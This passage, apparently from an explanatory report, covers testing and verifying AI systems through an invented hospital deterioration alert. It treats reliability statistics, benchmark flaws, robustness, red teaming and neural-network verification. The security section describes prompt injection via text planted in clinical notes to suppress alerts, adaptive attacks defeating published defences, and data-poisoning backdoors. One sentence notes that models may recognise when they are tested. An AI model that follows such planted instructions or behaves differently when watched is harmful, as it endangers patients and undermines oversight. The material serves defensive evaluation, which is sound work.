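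Aviation has much stricter targets. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation that even this target leaves about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait more than 1.1 million years, on average, to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

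Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that run slowly in service but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day in service and a tester can process each input in a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years. The hospital alert is closer to this case than to flight control, since a computer can replay months of a patient's readings in moments. But someone must also know the correct outcome for each replayed patient, and the number of real deteriorations on record will limit testing long before computer time does.

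Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They treated confidence as a degree of belief that grows with evidence. For an observer who starts with no opinion about a system and then sees it run for $t_0$ hours without failure, the probability that it will survive another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. Establishing even odds of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires first observing that many.

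Fixing each fault as it appears improves reliability more and more slowly. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, total testing time rose nearly 12-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, but the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054. This happens because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the remaining ones rarely do.

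Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a developer's good record with a long clean test improves confidence, but not dramatically. Even if ten out of ten past projects met their targets, an observer who again starts with no opinion would give the next one only an 11/12 probability of doing so. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its top safety level, but notes that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

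Testing the parts of a system separately can reduce the amount of testing needed. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe how BMW obtained approval for a car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams. They call building a car first and then trying to prove its safety by driving the "approval trap". In their simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. Over 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. Allowing for the small sample, Werling and colleagues put the sensors' failure rates at 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that two or more miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 in 100,000. Engineers would need about 100,000 encounters, 100 times as many, to get the same estimate by testing the car as a whole.

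The reduction in testing is justified only if the components fail independently. If fog blinded two sensors at once in 1 encounter in 10,000, the true failure rate would be about ten times the estimate, and a test of 1,000 encounters would probably include no such case. Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which separately written versions of a program failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for every version. Engineers who use this shortcut therefore need evidence about joint failures as well as individual ones.

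### Benchmark scores that mislead

Teams that buy a language model often receive benchmark scores with it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, which lets people compare models on equal terms. In January 2026 NIST published draft guidance, AI 800-2, on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practice in this area is only beginning to emerge and that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective.

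Leaked test data is one common problem. If the questions were in a model's training data, its score partly measures memory. A model that can answer 70% of new questions but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the benchmark will score 76%. Reusing old material raises the risk, and *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found that 38% reused items from earlier benchmarks or human exams. NIST has responded with an evaluation programme that keeps its test data out of developers' reach (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, July 2026).

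If a hospital patient was admitted twice, one admission may end up in the training data and the other in the test data, which is a less obvious form of data leakage. The supplier should keep all of a patient's records in the same set, and ideally test on data from months after the training period.

Marking is another source of error. Most benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used exact matching for at least some of their scoring, so a correct answer in an unexpected format can count as wrong. About 17% used a language model as a judge, which introduces other errors. Answer keys can also be wrong. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes such errors in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for AI agents (systems that carry out a task over several steps). When the key was wrong, an agent that had solved a task and was confident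 in its answer looked overconfident. On a subset of tasks with verified answers, nearly all the agents predicted their own success more accurately.

Marking errors matter most for accurate systems. If a system is wrong 1% of the time and the grader marks 2% of answers wrongly, the test will record failures on about 3% of answers, and two-thirds of those will be the grader's mistakes. Experts should re-mark a random sample of the answers, including some that the grader passed.

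Even a clean, well-marked benchmark may measure the wrong thing. The link between a score and the ability it stands for is called construct validity, a term from psychological testing. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that keeps the arithmetic easy because students sit it without calculators. A good score therefore does not show that a model can handle harder arithmetic. About 53% of the benchmarks they reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity, fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The papers reviewed date from 2018 to 2024, and the percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately.

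Comparing scores across several benchmarks can help check whether each one measures the ability it is meant to. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) draws two conditions from measurement theory: scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together, and they should be distinguishable from scores on tests of other abilities. This can expose a benchmark that measures something else, but it won't show that the shared ability is the one needed on a hospital ward. A model that does well on medical exam questions may still misread a hurried note that a patient "looks a bit grey". *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) warns that claims based on weak benchmarks could encourage the misuse of language models in medicine.

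Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3). Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the set, while generalized accuracy is performance on all the questions of that kind that the set might have contained. If a model answers the same 160 of 200 questions correctly on every run, its benchmark accuracy is 80% with no uncertainty. Its generalized accuracy is also about 80%, but with a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, because a different 200 questions could have given a different score.

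Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three popular benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the study, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The study also used a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. This method gave narrower error margins for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did, but it relies on more assumptions about the data. On one benchmark of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Engineers who write "difficult" scenarios for a model will probably misjudge the difficulty too.

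A hospital wants to know a system's generalized accuracy, meaning its accuracy on future patients, because it already knows the results for the 200 patients in its test. The Wilson bound for R1 is a bound on generalized accuracy. It also depends on the system behaving the same way in the test as in use, which is less certain for advanced language models that can recognise when someone is testing them.

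### Running the same case again

A language model often produces its output partly at random, so the alert could give two different scores for the same notes. If a patient's score is near the alert threshold, one run may call a nurse and the next may not. R2 counts lost and misdirected results, so it would not catch this. The hospital needs a separate requirement for run-to-run consistency, which is part of reliability. A simple measure is the share of records that lead to the same decision on all five runs.

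Average accuracy does not measure consistency. Two systems might each succeed on 70% of runs. One always succeeds on the same 70% of cases, so staff can learn which cases to take over. The other has a 70% chance of success on every case, so it will handle a given case correctly five times in a row only 17% of the time, and nobody can predict when it will fail.

Real models show this kind of difference. In NIST's summary, a group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models' results varied less between runs of the same question, but more between questions, than on the logic tasks.

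Researchers at Princeton University ran 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while a combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability improved only slightly. The researchers call the findings preliminary, because they used few benchmarks, and newer models may do better. The results are still a good reason not to infer consistency from accuracy.

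Repeated runs improve an estimate only up to a point. If a team runs $n$ cases $k$ times each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nk},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between cases and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance between runs of the same case. More runs shrink the second term but leave the first as it was.

A team that overlooks this can pass a system that should fail. Suppose the hospital runs the alert five times on 100 patients who deteriorated, and the alert finds the same 86 every time. If the team counts this as 430 successes in 500 trials, the Wilson lower bound is 82.7%, which would satisfy R1. But the hospital has tested only 100 patients, so the correct bound is 77.9%, which does not satisfy R1.

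## Testing robustness and security

The hospital's performance test used patient records from ordinary days on its wards, so few included a slipped sensor and none included a note written to deceive the model. A larger random sample would help little, because it would still include few rare faults and no attack that nobody has tried yet. Testers of robustness and security therefore create difficult inputs on purpose. The results show how the alert responds to a fault or an attack, but the hospital has to find out separately how often faults and attacks happen.

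### Corrupted inputs and injected faults

ISO's (2025) draft standard 24029-3, on the robustness of neural networks, describes two ways to decide which disturbances to test. Testers can start from the intended setting and break it down into conditions that might cause trouble, or start from failures seen in use. The hospital could list what can go wrong at each step as a reading travels from the patient's finger to the nurse's screen, then compare the list with the ward's equipment log.

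The draft calls for testing each disturbance separately where possible, and then in meaningful combinations. An alert might still work if either the oxygen reading or the breathing rate is missing, because the two carry similar information, but fail if both are missing.

Corrupting stored records mostly tests the model. To test the whole system, engineers use fault injection, which means deliberately breaking a component and observing how the rest responds. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Tigars Technical Notes*, describe tests of a self-driving golf cart in a simulator that could inject failures into the sensor data, and in a room where the real cart ran on rollers in front of printed panels. Several problems appeared only in the room. The vision model often mistook a panel with a car printed on it for a bed, probably because of the white space around the car. That error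 came partly from the test setup, but another problem was a real design flaw. After a single brake instruction, the cart could not accelerate again until it had stopped completely. The hospital should likewise unplug a real monitor beside an empty bed, as well as delete readings from a file.

When a patient's readings are missing, an alert that shows "no score, readings missing" is acceptable if a nurse then checks the patient, but one that shows a reassuring low score is not. Testers should count these outcomes separately.

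### Severity levels

The result of a robustness test depends heavily on how severe the disturbance is, so testers repeat the test at several levels. The levels should come from the setting. Suppose the hospital's logs show that monitors lose up to 10% of readings on a normal day and lost 20% on the worst night of the past year. The hospital tests both levels, and then 40% to see where the alert breaks down. It uses the same 200 deteriorating patients each time. These results are invented:

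| Readings missing | Patients found | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 172 of 200 | 86% |
| 10% | 168 of 200 | 84% |
| 20% | 158 of 200 | 79% |
| 40% | 122 of 200 | 61% |

The results plotted as a curve show recall falling slowly at first and then steeply. An average over the four rows would be 77.5%, but it would not be meaningful, because adding a fifth row at 60% would lower it without any change to the alert. ISO requires testers to set the largest acceptable drop in advance. If the hospital had allowed a drop of five percentage points, the alert would pass at 10% and fail at 20%.

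Such a curve can be misleading in two ways. Deleting readings at random is usually a milder test than real conditions, where a monitor fails and an hour of readings is lost. The totals also don't show which patients the alert caught. A fall from 172 to 168 could mean that the alert missed four patients it had caught before, or that it missed 14 and caught ten others. The second case would suggest that many scores are close to the alert threshold.

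R3 needs a different kind of test because it requires that the score never move by more than 0.08 when readings shift within measurement error. Suppose the score moves further only when six readings all err in the harmful direction, each in the outermost tenth of its range. A tester who shifted the readings at random would hit such a case about once in a million tries. A search that keeps the most damaging shift so far and builds on it will usually find one much sooner. Establishing R3 would still take a mathematical proof, because a search can miss cases that exist.

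### Metamorphic tests

Most robustness tests need a correct answer to compare each output with, and often nobody knows it. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. A metamorphic test avoids it by running the system on two related inputs and checking how the output changes. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of replacing a word with a synonym, which should not change whether a program classifies a text as positive or negative. The hospital could replace "short of breath" with "breathless" in its notes and check that the score stays the same.

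Other relations have a direction. Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, propose 12 for intensive care. For deterioration, the predicted risk should not fall when a patient's oxygen saturation drops by 5%, when breathing rises above 25 breaths a minute, or when mean blood pressure falls below 65 mmHg. If $f$ is the model, $x$ the patient's record and $\phi(x)$ the altered record, the test is

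$$f(\phi(x))\ge f(x)-\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance, here 0.01. A filter first removes altered records that no living patient could have.

Wu and colleagues tested five similar relations on three models that predict heart disease, using 61 test patients. All three models ranked patients well. Yet when they increased ST depression, a warning sign on a heart trace, each model violated the relation in at least 77% of patients. Because three different kinds of model failed in the same way, the cause may well lie in the data. Reversed outcome labels are worth ruling out, since the usual ranking score would not reveal them if the test labels were reversed too.

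The pilot's other main result is weaker than it looks. Wu and colleagues reversed the sign of every blood pressure in both the training and test data, then retrained the models. The ranking score hardly moved, while the violation rate fell from 31–67% to zero. A model can learn about as well from consistently reversed numbers, so the ranking score had little harm to detect. The violation rate fell to zero because the filter had rejected every patient for having a negative blood pressure. A simple range check would have caught the same fault. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026) suggests a way to avoid this confusion, with separate verdicts for passed tests, skipped tests and cases outside the relation's domain.

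Clinicians have not yet reviewed the 12 relations, and they should, because plausible relations can be false for some patients. For example, more oxygen is not always better for someone with chronic lung disease. Passing the tests is weak evidence by itself, since a model that gave every patient the same score would satisfy all 12 relations. The main advantage of the tests is that the hospital can run them inexpensively on every record it holds, because nobody has to establish what happened to each patient.

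### Threat models and red teams

Unlike a faulty sensor, an attacker can choose the worst moment to cause a failure. Security testing therefore starts with a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they want, and what they know and can reach. R4 includes a very short threat model, in which attackers can write in the notes but cannot alter the software. The hospital should specify who could do this. Nurses, doctors and agency staff write notes, and outsiders can add text too if the hospital pastes in referral letters or patients' online questionnaires. Any of these people could write in another language, even though the hospital's operating conditions cover only English.

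The people who then carry out the attacks are called the red team. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) traces the term to the US military, which used it by the 1960s for exercises that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) uses a working definition of AI red teaming as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities, but notes that the field has not agreed on its scope or how to judge it. It also reports that most AI experts overlook insiders, which is a serious omission for a hospital, where insiders write most of the notes.

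The hospital also has to decide how much to tell the red team. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who can inspect the model's internals, those who can see its numerical scores, and those who can see only its final output. It recommends giving human testers the details of any defence, because a defence that works only while it is secret may not work for long.

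Different attacks need different tests:

- **Poisoned training data.** Ordinary test scores cannot reveal a backdoor, because the test records will not contain the input that triggers it. Testers can check where each batch of data came from and look for groups of records that share an odd feature and the same label. They can also plant a harmless marker in a copy of the data to see whether the supplier's screening finds it.
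- **Leaked information.** Testers compare how the model treats patients from its training data with how it treats similar patients it has never seen. A clear difference could let an outsider work out whose records the supplier used. For models that write text, testers can put made-up strings in the training data and later try to get the model to reproduce them.
- **Hidden instructions.** In an attack called prompt injection, text that a system should treat as information contains instructions, and the model follows them. R4 covers this kind of attack.

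A supplier may offer a defence against hidden instructions, and its effectiveness depends on where it sits in the system. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups that guarded secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that did not fail was ordinary program code that checked each response before delivery, and it allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. That approach works for secrets because a program can recognise them, but it would not help with R4, because a suppressed score looks like any other low score. The hospital could instead calculate a second score from the vital signs alone, which text in the notes cannot affect.

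### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

The easiest security test replays a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues examined 12 published defences, and in earlier tests of this kind, attacks had reportedly almost never succeeded against most of them. Nasr and colleagues attacked each one adaptively, revising their attempts in response to the defence, using three automated methods and a competition with more than 500 people. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. One model, trained to resist hidden instructions, let through 2% of attacks on a fixed benchmark but 96% of the adaptive ones. On a subset of cases, automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants, taken together, succeeded 100% of the time. Nasr and colleagues chose to use a great deal of computing power, so the study shows that the defences can be broken but not how little computing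 power an attacker would need.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports a similar gap. CAISI staff and British colleagues used one set of tasks to develop new attacks against an agent that ran on a 2024 version of Claude, then tested the attacks on tasks they had held back. The strongest previously known attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The model is long out of date, but the design is still good because the held-back tasks show that the attacks were not merely fitted to the tasks used to develop them.

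Other studies find smaller gaps. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the most successful attack on each of several defences. On one small model, the average success rate rose from 21.7% for fixed attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones. The comparison is not quite fair, because they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases selected as vulnerable. In *AgentRedBench* (2026), adapting the attacks raised the success rate by only 8.3 percentage points. An AI attacker wrote new attacks for that test, and 65% of the successful ones worked on the first attempt.

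The size of the gap thus depends on how good the fixed attacks were. A fixed list is still useful for checking that an update has not reopened an old weakness, but the hospital should not accept one as its evidence for R4.

### What 299 failed attempts show

In the invented test, the hospital's red team tries 299 times to use planted text to suppress an alert that should fire, and fails every time. The zero-failure formula used for R2 gives a 95% upper confidence bound just below 1% on the attack success rate, so the alert satisfies R4.

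That bound applies only to attempts like the red team's, whereas real attackers search until something works and then reuse it. Suppose one wording in 1,000 would suppress an alert. A red team that tried 299 wordings at random would have a 74% chance of finding none that worked. An attacker who tried 3,000 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and could then use it on any patient whose notes they could access.

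A model that resists almost all attacks in a test can still have weaknesses that attackers can exploit repeatedly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts to hijack 13 AI models with hidden instructions. Participants succeeded against every model. The most resistant, Claude Opus 4.5, gave way in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, which would meet a 1% limit, but those successes covered 13 of 37 scenarios. When the organisers reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The 0.5% is low mainly because it counts all the failed attempts people made while looking for an attack that worked. The danger in practice may still be lower than these results suggest, because the participants knew more about their targets than most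 real attackers would.

The hospital should therefore report, beside R4's percentage, how many distinct attacks worked at all and how often each works when repeated. An attack that fails at first may succeed on a later attempt, because a language model's output varies. When CAISI made 25 attempts at each of five hijacking tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

### How much a clean result should change anyone's mind

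Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a clean test supports a claim of safety. Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model, that it produces harmful output at a rate $p$ or at half that rate. Each clean prompt favours the lower rate slightly. After $n$ of them, the odds on the higher rate have changed by the factor

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n.$$

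Testing 138 prompts without getting a harmful response halves the odds that the harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5%, and testing 458 cuts those odds to a tenth. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would be 67% sure of the lower rate after 138 such prompts and 91% sure after 458.

Kaur also gives a figure of 299 prompts, from the same zero-failure formula as the bound for R4. If none of the 299 prompts produces a failure, the odds that the higher of the two hypothesized rates is correct fall by a factor of about 4.5.

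The number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the harm rate. For a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, just halving the odds takes 13,862 prompts. Testers who can run at most 100,000 prompts cannot halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, and Kaur concludes that developers should then look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks. The limit depends on the testing budget, and running ten million prompts would lower it a hundredfold. Kaur calls the mathematics elementary, and the underlying bound dates from 1983.

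The theorem's assumptions are harder to meet than its sample size requirements. It assumes that prompts are roughly independent, but red teams tend to write similar ones. If the hospital's 299 attempts came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would provide about as much information as 157 independent attempts, and the upper bound on the success rate would rise to about 1.9%. As with R2, the test cases must also resemble those the system will encounter in use.

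The scoring rule is fixed too, but testers can choose a more sensitive one. If the hospital also counted cases where planted text lowers a score without suppressing the alert, it would record more events and learn more from each attempt.

In adaptive testing, where a tester bases each attempt on the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, however many attempts it includes. The hospital therefore can't apply the formula to 299 attempts by one person who learned along the way. To get the bound, it needs separate attempts drawn from a fixed plan, but these least resemble what a determined attacker would do. The hospital would do well to run both kinds of test and report them separately.

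A red-team campaign can provide much stronger evidence about a system's safety than a single prompt. Suppose a red team would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team fails to break a system, the odds that it is unsafe fall to one-ninth of their previous value. If the team would break acceptable systems 85% of the time, the same failure cuts the odds only to two-thirds of their previous value. These rates are illustrative, and real ones are hard to get. Kaur recommends estimating the rate for unsafe systems with a positive control, in which the team attacks a system with a known weakness. The rate for acceptable systems is harder to estimate because someone must first know that a system is acceptable.

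### When to stop

Red teams rarely run out of attacks that work. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, the number of successful attacks on each model kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

When red teaming starts to find fewer vulnerabilities, the cause may be the attacker's limits rather than a safer system. *ARES* (2026) reports that after one round of repairs, the rate at which red teaming found vulnerabilities fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. The repairs may well have been good, but an attacker that kept using the same kinds of attack would also find little if the repairs covered only those kinds. Automated attackers can also become less varied as they learn. In the three runs described in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the variety of attacks had fallen by 37% to 39% on one measure by round 12, even though the attacker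 was succeeding more often than at the start. The fall was smaller after adjusting for the length of the attacks.

The hospital should set its stopping rule before red teaming begins. The rule could require a minimum number of hours on each part of the threat model, followed by a period in which nobody finds a new kind of weakness. Finding a new wording of an old attack would not extend the testing, but a repair would, because it changes the system. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that red teaming cannot guarantee complete coverage and recommends documenting the remaining uncertainty.

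When a red team finds no weaknesses, that result is informative only to the extent that the team would have found a weakness if there had been one. The hospital can check this by planting weaknesses in a copy of the alert without telling the team where they are. If it plants five and the team finds them all, the team could still be missing up to 45% of similar weaknesses, by the zero-failure formula. The exercise doesn't measure how often the team would miss kinds of weakness that the hospital did not think to plant.

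## Verification: checking a system against its specification

The hospital now has test results for several of its requirements, and verification means comparing them with the specification line by line. Most of this work is clerical, and it catches a surprising number of problems. But only a mathematical proof can establish R3.

### Tracing requirements to evidence

Traceability means that a reviewer can start from any requirement and find the part of the system that has to meet it, along with the evidence that it does. The reviewer can also go the other way, from a part of the system to the requirement it serves. Teams usually keep these links in a table. The hospital's might begin like this:

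| | Part of the system | Evidence | Changes that make the evidence out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, performance | Model and alert threshold | 172 of 200 deteriorating patients found, and a count of false alarms | Retrained model, new threshold, different mix of wards |
| R2, reliability | Software between the model and the chart | 2,995 records with none lost or misdirected | Any update to that software |
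| R3, robustness | Model | A proof, or a search for the worst case if nobody can produce one | Retrained model, monitors with a larger measurement error |
| R4, security | Model, and every route by which text enters the notes | 299 failed attempts from a fixed plan | Retrained model, a new source of text such as patient questionnaires |

Working forwards exposes requirements without evidence. R1 covers both recall and false alarms, and a team could easily record the 172 patients as evidence of recall but forget to count the false alarms. Working backwards exposes functions that nobody asked for, such as a leftover feature that emails a daily list of patients' scores to the supplier.

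Backward tracing stops at the model, because no single weight in a network implements R1 or R3. The team can trace requirements only to things it controlled, such as the training data. If engineers added records with slightly shifted readings to help the model meet R3, they should document why. Otherwise someone may later delete those records to save training time.

Reviewers can start checking designs and data before anything runs. They might check that the design has every alert show the vital sign that triggered it, and that the training records come only from adults on general wards. ISO/IEC points out in its draft on verification and validation that formal methods can also start early, whereas simulation has to wait for a prototype.

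Static analysis of the code can then find a Fahrenheit temperature used in a formula written for Celsius, or a path through the program that produces a result without a patient number. Finally, engineers write tests for each requirement, concentrating on its limits, such as a score exactly at the alert threshold. For ordinary software, they also measure how much of the code the tests run, but this measure is of little use for a neural network because processing a single patient record usually runs every line.

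### A proof about a very small network

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) divides formal verification into three steps. Engineers describe the system in a model that captures all its possible behaviours, state the requirement mathematically, and apply a method that checks the model against the requirement. The result is a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer. Neural networks suit the first step well because they are already mathematical functions.

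Suppose the hospital's risk score came from a network with two inputs, both rescaled vital signs, and two hidden units:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1),\qquad \text{score}=0.3h_1+0.2h_2.$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. A patient with readings of 1.0 and 0.5 has $h_1=h_2=0.5$ and a score of 0.25. Measurement error can shift each reading by up to 0.1, and R3 allows the score to change by at most 0.08.

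Interval arithmetic is the quickest method, and it carries a lowest and a highest value through the network one step at a time. Here $x_1$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and $x_2$ between 0.4 and 0.6, so $x_1-x_2$ and $x_1+x_2-1$ both lie between 0.3 and 0.7. The score then lies between $0.3\times0.3+0.2\times0.3=0.15$ and $0.3\times0.7+0.2\times0.7=0.35$. This range allows the score to move by 0.10 either way, which is too much for R3.

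This result is inconclusive, and it doesn't mean that the network violates R3. The calculation is loose because it treats the two units separately. $h_1$ reaches its maximum only when $x_2$ is 0.4 and $h_2$ only when $x_2$ is 0.6, but no patient has both readings at once.

An exact analysis keeps track of the inputs. Both units stay positive throughout the range, so ReLU changes nothing and the score simplifies to

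$$0.3(x_1-x_2)+0.2(x_1+x_2-1)=0.5x_1-0.1x_2-0.2.$$

The score is lowest, at 0.19, when the readings are 0.9 and 0.6, and highest, at 0.31, when they are 1.1 and 0.4. It can therefore move by at most 0.06 in either direction, which proves that R3 holds for this patient.

R3 has to hold for all patients, and for a network this small the hospital can prove that too. Each hidden unit is either on or off, which gives four patterns, and within each pattern the score is a linear formula. Shifting both readings by up to 0.1 moves the score by at most 0.06 if $h_1$ is on, with or without $h_2$, by at most 0.04 if only $h_2$ is on, and not at all if both are off. The score does not jump where the pattern changes, so such a shift cannot move any patient's score by more than 0.06.

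Each unit can be on or off, so the number of possible patterns doubles with every added unit. A network with 300 units has up to $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $2\times10^{90}$. Exact solvers avoid listing them all by searching for an input that breaks the requirement and discarding whole groups of patterns as soon as they find a contradiction. If the full search finds no such input, the requirement holds. Exact solvers still become very slow on large networks.

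### Linear bounds and branch-and-bound

Faster methods use bounds that are tighter than those from interval arithmetic but need less computation than an exact search. For example, a second invented patient has readings of 0.75 and 0.25 and a score of 0.15. The first unit is always on, but $x_1+x_2-1$ ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, so the second may be on or off. Interval arithmetic again allows a movement of 0.10.

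A linear bound replaces the bent ReLU function with a straight line that never falls below it. If $z$ is the number entering the second unit, the line $0.5z+0.1$ does this over the range from −0.2 to 0.2. The score then cannot exceed

$$0.3(x_1-x_2)+0.2\bigl(0.5(x_1+x_2-1)+0.1\bigr)=0.4x_1-0.2x_2-0.08,$$

which is at most 0.23. The upward movement is at most 0.08, so the patient passes R3 with nothing to spare, and a rounding error in the verifier could turn the pass into a failure.

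Branch-and-bound improves the estimate by splitting the problem into cases. If the second unit is on, the score is $0.5x_1-0.1x_2-0.2$. If it is off, the score is $0.3(x_1-x_2)$. In both cases the score stays between 0.09 and 0.21, so the true limit on the movement is 0.06. On a large network, the verifier splits only the units that matter most, calculates new bounds for each case, and keeps splitting until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

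### ACAS Xu and the verification competition

The best-known early application involved ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce its advice. Each network takes five numbers describing the two aircraft and scores five turn advisories. In 2017 Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an exact solver, and used it to check these networks against ten properties. One property is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

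The ACAS Xu networks have 300 hidden units each. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results of a later competition in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organisers ran 13 verification tools on standard hardware and allowed just under two minutes for each ACAS Xu check. Three tools solved all 186 checks.

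"Solved" means that a tool reached a definite answer, which may be bad news. In 47 of the 186 checks, the answer was a counterexample. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on five tasks show how much the difficulty varies:

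| Task | Parameters per network | Share solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Classifying images into 100 types | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 | 127 | 33 |
| VGG-16, an older image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 18 | 0 |

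Size alone does not explain these results. Some of the VGG-16 checks change only one pixel. The vision transformers are nearly 2,000 times smaller, but tight bounds are harder to calculate for them because transformers, the type of network behind large language models, multiply their internal values together. The organisers had also removed the easy cases from the vision transformer task. These transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

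Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this reduces its performance. One of the competition's image classifiers labelled 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, a verifier could also prove that the answer stayed correct when every pixel changed by up to 2 steps on a 255-step scale. The equivalent network for changes of up to 8 steps labelled 57.2% correctly, and a verifier could prove that the answer stayed correct for 35.5%.

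Verifiers can themselves be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer checks. This result deserves caution because the task's designers had removed the cases with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other tasks. Some tasks now contain hidden counterexamples to catch such errors, and Ladner and colleagues hope that tools will eventually have to output proofs that a separate program can check.

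The design of the hospital's real alert determines whether the hospital can prove R3 for it. In one design, a large language model turns the notes into a few numbers, and a small network combines those numbers with the readings. Because R3 concerns only errors in the readings, the verifier then has to handle only the small network, for every value the numbers could take. If the supplier instead puts the readings into the language model's prompt, no current tool can prove R3. The hospital should settle the design before it buys the system.

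### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a weaker guarantee for networks too large for these verifiers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The system adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each and returns the most common answer. This method doesn't require any knowledge of how the model works inside.

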